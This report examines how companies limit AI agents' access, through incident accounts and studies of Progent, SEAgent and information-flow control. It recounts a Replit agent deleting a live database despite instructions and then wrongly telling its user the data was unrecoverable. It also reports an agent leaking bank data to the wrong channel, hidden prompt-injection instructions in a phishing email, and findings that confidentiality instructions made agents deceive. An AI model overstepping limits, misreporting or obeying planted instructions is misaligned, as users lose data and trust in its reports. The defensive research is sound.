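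Suppose, to use invented figures, that the wallet team starts 15 new versions of its programs a week and each waits 20 minutes for approval. The team would wait five hours a week, and an urgent repair at night would need two people awake. Binance would find this a small burden for a service that can move billions of dollars, and it would affect few people. A person familiar with the theft told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. Applying the same rule to every program in the company would slow down hundreds of harmless changes, and people would start approving them without looking.

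Stricter controls on engineers' computers are the more obvious remedy, but they interfere more with daily work because developers routinely install and run unfamiliar software. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without doing harm. Segal suggests running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, which would have protected B's computer.

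Preventing the AI tool from acting on a colleague's computer might also have worked, because the attackers would then have needed another route from B to A and C. Binance has not said what its staff used the tool for, so it is unclear what they would have lost from this limit.

Binance has also tested its staff with simulated attacks. InternetUA reports that seven employees failed. Each received a serious warning and was told that failing again could lead to dismissal. Segal instead wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a suspicion that a job interview has infected their work computer, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting. The attackers controlled B's computer for weeks before they used the AI tool, and a prompt report could have ended the attack before then. Segal stresses that he does not know whether B suspected anything.

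### A bank report in the wrong channel

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a "CFO" agent to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat with his agents.

On its first monthly run, Mac's agent posted a report of his personal bank balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. His head of product wrote to say that he seemed to have meant to post the company's bank balance. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the episode from a Business Insider article.

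Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had stayed within its access to the bank. But Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could post in Slack even though its job had nothing to do with Slack. A similar name was then enough to cause the failure. Unlike at daily.dev, where shared credentials gave one colleague another's access, every credential here belonged to the right person.

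The label "read-only" may have made the arrangement look safer than it was. Read-only access stopped the agent from moving Mac's money but, as with Archestra's agent, did not limit where the information could go or who would read it.

Sharing connections between agents multiplies the possible mistakes. Suppose someone has five agents, each of which reads one source and reports to one place. If each agent has only its own connections, information can take only the five routes the owner intended. If all five share their connections, any agent can carry information from any source to any place, which makes 25 routes, including 20 that the owner may never have thought about.

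Information can also leak from work to personal channels, and Heaton thinks businesses should worry more about that. An agent connected to a work mailbox could just as easily post a customer's contract in a family group chat. Heaton's firm, Steelwise, also reports that coding agents at more than 300 organisations made over 13,000 internal screenshots public, again without an attacker.

### Limiting where an agent can send things

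The simplest limit for Mac's report is a fixed destination. Mac selects the chat once, by its unique identifier, and ordinary software sends the model's text there, so the model never chooses a channel. A check like Imprint's, which rejects channels that don't exist, would not have caught this mistake because "Exec-team" was a real channel.

A fixed destination costs almost nothing for a report that goes to the same person every month. It suits an assistant like Nora much less, since people ask it to post in many places. There the software could check the audience instead. Let *P* be the people allowed to see the source and *M* the members of the channel. The software posts only if every member of the channel is also allowed to see the source, or in symbols:

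*M* ⊆ *P*

For Mac's bank accounts, *P* contains only Mac, so his private chat passes the test and the company channel fails it, no matter how similar their names are. If a report draws on several sources, every member of the chat or channel receiving it must be allowed to see all of them.

The rule would block a good deal of normal work, because people often share conclusions from restricted files. A finance director, for example, may want to tell next year's total pay budget to 30 managers who aren't allowed to open the payroll file it comes from. A program can't easily tell a harmless total from a list of salaries, so the company would need a way for the director to approve exceptions. The check also applies only when a message is posted, so someone who joins the channel a month later may be able to scroll back and read it.

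Another option is for a person to approve each message before it goes out, as at Domu. Igor Epshteyn, who runs the software company Coherent Solutions, recommends this for emails and Slack replies in Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*. He argues that it keeps much of the saving in time. But the person approving has to notice the right thing. Every figure in Mac's report was presumably what he had asked for, and the only error was the name of the channel. A preview that showed "Exec-team, 9 members" would have given him a better chance of catching it than one that showed only the text. (The number is invented.)

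Mac instead disconnected everything, including his calendars, Google account, bank and payments. That removed the risk, but it also ended all the useful work the agents did with those connections. Narrower connections would have let him keep the monthly report.

Controlling what an agent sends does not protect people from acting on misleading output. Heaton describes a phishing email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An agent that can only write summaries for one employee could still pass on that task. He proposes a rule that staff check the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments.

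### Deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a software company. The agent used a token that gave it more authority than its task needed. As with Mac's report, the permission was valid, but nobody wanted the action.

Something similar had happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an application with an agent made by Replit, whose product lets people write and run software in a browser. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

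Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep the database used for development separate from the live one. This would have prevented the loss, because the agent could have deleted only the development copy, which Lemkin could have replaced.

Giving the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one makes some work slower. A fault may appear only with real data, so a developer may have to reproduce it in the copy before the agent can investigate. The copy also goes out of date. If it contains real customers' details, the company has another store of personal data to protect. If those details are replaced with invented ones, someone has to keep them realistic. A person or a tested program also has to make each change to the live database as a separate step.

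For a case like PocketOS, the most direct limit is a token that cannot delete databases. This would cause little trouble for an agent that never needs to delete one, but some coding agents create temporary databases for tests and should delete them afterwards. The hosting software could record which identity created each database and let the agent delete only its own. The agent could then remove its test databases but not the one that customers use.

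Delayed deletion protects against mistakes that the permissions allow. When an agent deletes a database, the software hides it at once but keeps the contents for, say, seven days. A company that normally deletes 20 GB a day would have to store an extra 140 GB, which costs very little. But a customer who has asked the company to erase personal data may have to wait, and the delay doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites every record instead of deleting the database.

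Backups cover that case if the agent's token can't delete them too. With hourly backups, a company would lose at most an hour of changes, and about half an hour on average. It should test restoring from the backups before it needs them. Lemkin's experience is also a reason not to rely on what an agent says about whether the data can be recovered.

A company can tolerate some destructive mistakes by an agent if it keeps backups, but backups don't help when a message reaches the wrong people. Mac could delete the post, but his head of product had already read it. If a company has good backups and time to build only one strict control, limiting where agents can send information is probably the better choice.

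### How common over-wide access is

Several sources suggest that companies often give agents too much access, but none of them provides a reliable rate.

Salesforce's *5 AI Agent Pitfalls That Will Sink Your Agentic Enterprise* gives the most specific description, based on more than 80 deployments of Salesforce's own agent product. Salesforce calls permissions beyond an agent's needs the most significant security risk it has seen in building agents. It has found that customers often give an agent a copy of an administrator's profile, or reuse an account with permission to "Modify All Data". Some also place the agent's account in their company's role hierarchy, where it inherits access to other people's records.

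It attributes this to convenience, since a missing permission never stops an agent that has access to everything. Salesforce recommends starting from no access and adding only what each action requires, which takes longer to set up.

Salesforce gives no figure for "often", which could mean ten of the 80 deployments or 60. The company sells the product and profits when customers believe they can make it safe by following its advice. But it has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in how people use its own software.

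Tilo reports that Clutch, a directory where businesses look for suppliers, surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. Of these, 64% had tried to build an AI agent, and 95% of those had succeeded, or about 670 people.

| What the workers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their agent has access to company data of some kind | 91% |
| It has access to customer or client data | 73% |
| It has access to employee or HR data | 49% |
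| It has access to financial records | 33% |
| They know exactly what data it has access to | 74% |
| It has sent something it shouldn't have | 49% |
| It has deleted or changed something it shouldn't have | 42% |

The first four rows show how much these agents can reach, but not whether that is too much, since an agent that answers customers' questions needs customer data. The fifth row is more relevant to over-wide access, because about a quarter of the workers did not claim to know exactly what their agents could see. Clutch adds that the rest may be overconfident, since an agent connected to several systems can have access that its builder has not noticed.

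The last two rows match what happened to Mac and PocketOS. They count people who have had the problem at least once, so the figures can look alarming even if the problem is rare per task. If each person had used an agent for 100 tasks, and each task had an independent chance of about one in 150 of sending something wrongly, 49% of them would have seen it happen. The survey also relies on people's own judgement of what the agent shouldn't have done, which could include a clumsy email as well as a leaked contract. Clutch makes money by connecting companies with suppliers, some of which sell help with AI. Two of the executives quoted in its report run such businesses or sell related advice.

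One cause of wide access is a default setting that anyone can check. Heaton quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that employees can by default let an outside application read their work mailbox. Unless an administrator has changed that setting, an employee can connect a personal agent with one click, without telling anyone. Google's system for businesses raises the same issue of whether staff can connect outside applications without an administrator's agreement.

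Heaton sells reviews of this kind of access, but his advice is moderate. He opposes a ban on AI assistants because it would lead people to forward work emails to personal accounts, where the company has no control. He would let employees connect applications from verified publishers that ask only for low-risk permissions, and send every other request to a named person. The main drawback is the time that person would spend on requests, and if answers take a week, some employees will forward their email anyway.

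A company can learn more about its own agents by comparing the permissions each one has with those it uses than by reading any of these sources. Suppose an agent has 40 permissions and, according to its logs, used nine of them in the past three months. The other 31 are candidates for removal. The owner should first check whether any are needed for a rare job, such as preparing the annual accounts, and could restore those when the job comes round. The comparison will miss permissions that an agent uses but shouldn't have, such as the Slack access that Mac's finance agent used on its first run.

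## Experiments on who should enforce access rules: the model or the software around it

Even without the permissions it never uses, an agent still has access to data that only some of its users should see. An HR agent needs the salary file when the head of payroll asks about pay, but must not reveal it to a trainee who asks the same question. The company can train or instruct the model to refuse the trainee, or it can have ordinary software check the trainee's permissions so that the model never receives the file. Researchers have tested both approaches since 2025.

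### Training a model to refuse the wrong people

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge a request by the role of the person making it, such as "CEO" or "IT support". They compared three methods. The first used BERT models, small language models suited to sorting text into categories, to mark each request as granted or denied. The second trained larger language models to give the same decision as a single word, "True" or "False". The third trained the model to either answer the question or refuse, without a separate access decision.

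The training examples came from two datasets, each adapted to two invented companies with 20 roles. For one, the researchers used software to group similar requests from an existing collection of about 15,000 general requests, then assigned the groups to roles. For the other, GPT-4.1 mini wrote requests to suit each role. Every version had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test requests.

| Method | Best accuracy, existing requests | Best accuracy, generated requests |
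|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Larger model answering "True" or "False" | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Model that answers or refuses | 79.7% | 85.3% |

(The paper's conclusion credits the larger models with the 90.0%, but its results give that figure to a BERT model.)

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that matter very differently to a company. The most accurate model refused 4.7% of permitted requests but allowed 18.9% of forbidden ones. As with Smith's credentials, employees are likely to complain when they are wrongly refused access but not when they are wrongly given it.

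The models refused nearly every request from a role that did not exist in the company. They were less reliable at refusing real employees who asked for someone else's information, which is the usual case at work. The best BERT model refused 81.1% of those requests. It refused only 48.8% of requests in which the role was garbled, for example "01.02" in place of "1.2", though a company's login system should rarely supply a garbled role.

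Rewording requests made little difference to accuracy. The same model was right on 90.8% of requests that paraphrased its training examples and 89.2% of entirely new ones. False claims of authority in a request caused more errors. One of the larger models handled 70% of these requests correctly, and 87% after training on similar tricks. By contrast, a model trained to refuse certain topics to everyone did so more than 99% of the time. Models seem to learn a blanket ban much more easily than a rule that depends on who is asking.

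These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest models in the study were tiny by current standards. The rules for the existing requests were also somewhat arbitrary, since software had assigned the requests to roles by similarity. A stronger model trained this way would probably do better, but the company would probably have to retrain it whenever it created a role or changed what an existing one could see, whereas an administrator can change a file permission in a minute.

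### Telling an agent what is confidential

Instructions are easier to change than training. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested how well instructions work for agents that handle customer records. The researchers filled two test systems with a total of 83,670 invented records. For each system, they wrote 240 requests that an agent should refuse, which asked for another customer's details, internal figures or company knowledge such as unpublished prices.

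With the standard prompt, the nine models refused between 0% and 2.9% of these requests. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information, the models refused between 1.7% and 62.9%. GPT-4o mini refused most often, though its rate was only 47.9% in longer conversations. The instruction also made some agents worse at ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two customer-service tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, though a few models' scores did not fall.

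An agent that fails to refuse a request for confidential information does not always leak it. These agents failed at many ordinary tasks, so they may sometimes have searched for the information and not found it.

All nine models are old, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. The journal version, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, 2026), has the same main findings. The closest recent test is *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark covering similar work. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, its 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5, avoided forbidden actions in 91.2% of trials. They did so and also completed the task in only 66.8%, compared with a completion rate of 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions. Current agents therefore follow such rules far more often than the 2025 results would suggest, but they still broke them in nearly one trial in 11.

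How often agents leak private data depends heavily on the model. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found leak rates from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *WeClawArena* (2026) found that attacks on private data succeeded in 21.7% of attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.1 and in none of 106 against Opus 4.7, or three of 106 when a different model judged the results. A company that relied on its model to protect private data would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed models.

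Telling an agent to keep a secret can also make it less honest. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated an office in which agents planned a project on behalf of employees. Across seven open-weight models, telling agents to keep some information confidential cut the share of agents that deceived nobody from 38% to about 20%. Both false claims and misdirection increased. An internal agent that invents a reason for withholding a figure could do more harm than one that refuses, because a colleague may act on the invented reason.

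Training on least privilege itself looks more promising. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that this training raised the share of tasks a model finished safely by 34 percentage points. The paper still recommends keeping sensitive operations behind separate, trusted software.

### Checking each tool call with Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is software that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules, before the call runs. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the inputs. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do or return a message that lets the agent try something else.

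Here is an invented policy for a support agent that may read tickets and refund at most $50:

```
allow  read_ticket
allow  refund  when amount > 0 and amount <= 50
```

Suppose an employee asks the agent to deal with two complaints. For a late delivery, the model calls `refund` with an amount of 35. The rule for `refund` allows amounts above zero and up to 50, so the software passes the call to the payment system. For a broken lamp, the model calls `refund` with an amount of 80. This is over the limit and no other rule applies, so the software blocks the call. The agent can then tell the employee that a manager has to make this refund.

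The second call would fail even if the ticket contained a convincing claim that the chief executive had approved $80. The software checks only the tool's name and the amount, so the claim cannot affect the result.

Software enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the payment system counts in cents, the refund policy above allows refunds of only up to 50 cents. The agent could also refund $40 twice for the same lamp, because the software checks each call separately. To prevent that, the refund tool would have to keep a running total for each ticket.

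People can write rules like these that apply to every task. Progent also has a language model write a narrower policy for each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account.

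A program called a solver, which can check a logical statement for all possible inputs, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. The limit on Slack messages passes this test. Adding the mail and Slack tools does not, so it needs approval. If one of the emails contained planted text that misled the model into proposing a tool for sending the mail elsewhere, that would need approval too.

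Shi and colleagues tested Progent, mostly with GPT-4o, on two sets of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one set, AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it.

In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the rules that a model had written. This is encouraging for model-written policies, but provides little evidence about the solver. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but at 200 requests a day with three updates each, someone would have to review 36 expansions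 a day.

### Checking the path to a tool with SEAgent

SEAgent instead applies rules to whole categories of tools. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a mandatory access control framework, one in which central rules bind every program, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*.

In SEAgent, each tool has five labels, which record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive the action is, whether the tool's output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. Agents and document stores have labels too. As the agent works, SEAgent maps which tools, documents and other agents have given the agent information. Before each tool call, it checks the path on that map against its policies. One policy blocks a moderately or highly sensitive action if the agent has already read unchecked material from outside.

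Ji and colleagues wrote four such policies for their tests. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them.

| | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| A policy contains | Tools and the inputs they may receive | Labels and the paths between tools that should be blocked |
| Software checks it | Before each tool call | Before each tool call, taking earlier steps into account |
| Who writes it | People write standing rules; a model writes rules for each task | People write the rules; a model proposes labels and people correct them |
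| If no rule matches | It blocks the call | It allows the call |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Fell from 39.1% to 0% |
| Effect on ordinary tasks | Little change reported | Mixed |

With correct labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in both of its main test sets. Its effect on ordinary work is harder to judge because Ji and colleagues measured it on different tasks. In one version of these tasks, agents with SEAgent did slightly better than unprotected agents when a task needed one tool or at least three, but worse when it needed two (71.3% correct against 79.3%). In another version, which also used SEAgent's memory component, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, though the memory component may have caused some of that drop.

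These tests could easily miss work that the policies make impossible. For example, the policy on outside material blocks a support agent from reading a customer's email and then issuing a refund. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks in the first version. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to book an appointment or record health data. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would let the tasks through, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also remove the protection against instructions planted there.

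When a policy tells SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. In a company, this would let an employee weaken a central rule with one click, so administrators might want to keep that option for themselves.

### Following data after the agent has read it

Progent's rules resemble ordinary permissions because they limit what an agent may do at each step. SEAgent also considers where information came from. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, explains the difference. Access control decides whether the agent may read something. Information-flow control labels what the agent reads, keeps the label on anything made from it and restricts where labelled information may go.

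Suppose the support agent may read tickets and post in Slack. One ticket contains a customer's home address, and the agent includes it in a message to a channel that the whole company can read. Access control allows both reading the ticket and posting the message. Under information-flow control, the address is labelled "support only", the message inherits that label, and the software blocks it from being posted outside the support team's channels. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, was similarly dangerous because the employee was allowed to read the files that could then leave the company.

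Archestra and Abnormal use simple versions of this idea by removing an agent's ability to publish or write after it reads internal data. Labelling individual pieces of information would be more precise, because an agent could then read a confidential ticket and still post an unrelated public notice in the same session.

Labels also help when answers that are each permitted reveal something private in combination. Suppose a manager may see average salaries but not individual ones. The agent reports that a team of five earns $60,000 on average, and later that the four members other than Dana average $55,000. The team's total is $300,000 and the other four earn $220,000, so Dana earns $80,000. If someone had written a rule for this case, software that kept a "salary" label on both answers could recognise that the second was going to the same person as the first and ask for approval before releasing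 it.

Lahjouji and Colaco found that information-flow control was the only method in their survey to cover both leaks that build up over several steps and facts that someone can infer over a session. They recommend it to builders who can adopt only one advanced method, though they rate it as still emerging and access control as mature.

One practical problem is that labels spread. If an agent summarises 20 documents and one is confidential, the whole summary may become confidential, even if nothing from that document is in it. A model usually can't show which documents shaped a sentence, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Employees would then either lose access to harmless summaries or keep asking someone to remove the labels.

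Nobody yet knows how well these methods protect a complete internal agent. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests one across databases, documents, tools, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass separate tests of its database and memory, and still store someone's salary in one conversation and reveal it to another user in the next.

### Rules for tasks that nobody listed

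The main objection to outside enforcement is that someone has to write the rules. This is easy for refunds but much harder for an assistant like Nora or Smith, whose users keep giving it new jobs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which favours enforcement outside the model, acknowledges the difficulty. Agents combine tools as they go and can visit any web address, so the list of possible actions is endless. Companies also write their requirements in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

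If the company gives its support agent a new tool for sending replacement goods, Progent blocks it by default, so customers wait until someone adds a rule. SEAgent lets the agent use the tool unless a policy blocks the path, so the agent may send out expensive goods before anyone has considered a limit. As with daily.dev's lists, blocking is usually the better default for tools that spend money or share data. Delaying a tool that only searches public help pages would gain the company very little.

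Labels reduce the work because nobody has to write a separate rule for every route between tools. With SEAgent, someone gives a new tool five labels, and the existing policies then apply to it. But one wrong label affects every policy that uses it.

If the model enforces the rules, somebody still has to decide which refunds are acceptable and put that in a prompt or in training examples. The advantage of a model is that it can apply a vague rule that software can't, such as "give a refund when the customer has been treated unfairly". It's useful to combine the two, with the model deciding who deserves a refund and the software capping each refund at $50 to limit the loss from bad decisions.

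For that reason, the objection is weakest where the possible harm is easy to define, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, and strongest where the harm depends on context, as when an agent decides whether a summary reveals too much about a colleague's illness. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover harmful text in an agent's answers, or attacks that stay within what the task requires. If a ticket tricked the agent in the example into giving an undeserved $50 refund, the refund would pass every check.

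### Policies written by models

If people can't write a policy for every task, a language model might be able to. How well this has worked so far depends heavily on what the model has to write.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written access rules directly into code. The model mistranslated 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something. Typically, it set the default to "not allowed" but wrote no rule that forbade the action, so a permission elsewhere could still allow it. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that depended on who owned a record. For example, "staff may edit their own expense claims" would become permission for staff to edit anyone's. It also dropped 44% of conditions about a record's status, such as whether a ticket was open.

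These errors are hard to spot because the code runs normally. In *Reparo* (2026), a program returned faulty policies to the model for repair, after which 99% to 100% were valid. Validity means only that the policy language accepts the code, so a valid policy can still let everyone edit all expense claims.

Better methods can catch some of the omissions. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026) had a model draft policies from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, then criticise and revise them. On a set of medical tasks, these policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-written code did, though wider coverage doesn't show that each rule is right.

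*ActGov* (2026) lets a model propose policies but not put them into effect. A solver must first prove that the new set of policies stays within limits fixed in advance. If the company has set a limit of $50, the solver can reject any policy that allows more, but it can't detect that the company forgot to set a limit on replacement goods.

Progent's model-written policies did much better than the direct translations. Even without later updates, they cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. One likely reason is that Progent's model only had to pick out the few tools that one request needed, so it could leave out a condition and still block most attacks. When a model translates company-wide rules, it sets what everyone may do, and one missing condition can expose every expense claim. This suggests using models to narrow an agent's access for each task, within limits that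 people have written and checked.

Those limits have to be explicit. Progent checks the company's standing rules first, and if none of them matches a call, it goes on to the policy written for the task. If the company used the two-line refund policy as its standing rules, an $80 refund would match neither line, and a model-written policy could then allow it. The company needs a third line:

```
forbid refund when amount > 50
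```

This is the kind of line that the direct translations most often left out.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also raises the concern that, in Progent, planted text could lead the model to loosen a policy during a task. The solver check prevents this only if the person or software reviewing expansions rejects the bad ones. A standing rule against large refunds would hold even if the reviewer approved every expansion.

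A company can test a policy, whoever wrote it, with requests whose right answers it already knows. Tests for the refund agent could check that the policy allows a $50 refund and rejects a refund of $50.01, a negative amount, and a second refund on the same ticket. Running these tests after every change takes seconds. Someone also has to be responsible for updating both the rule and the tests if, for example, the company raises the limit to $75.
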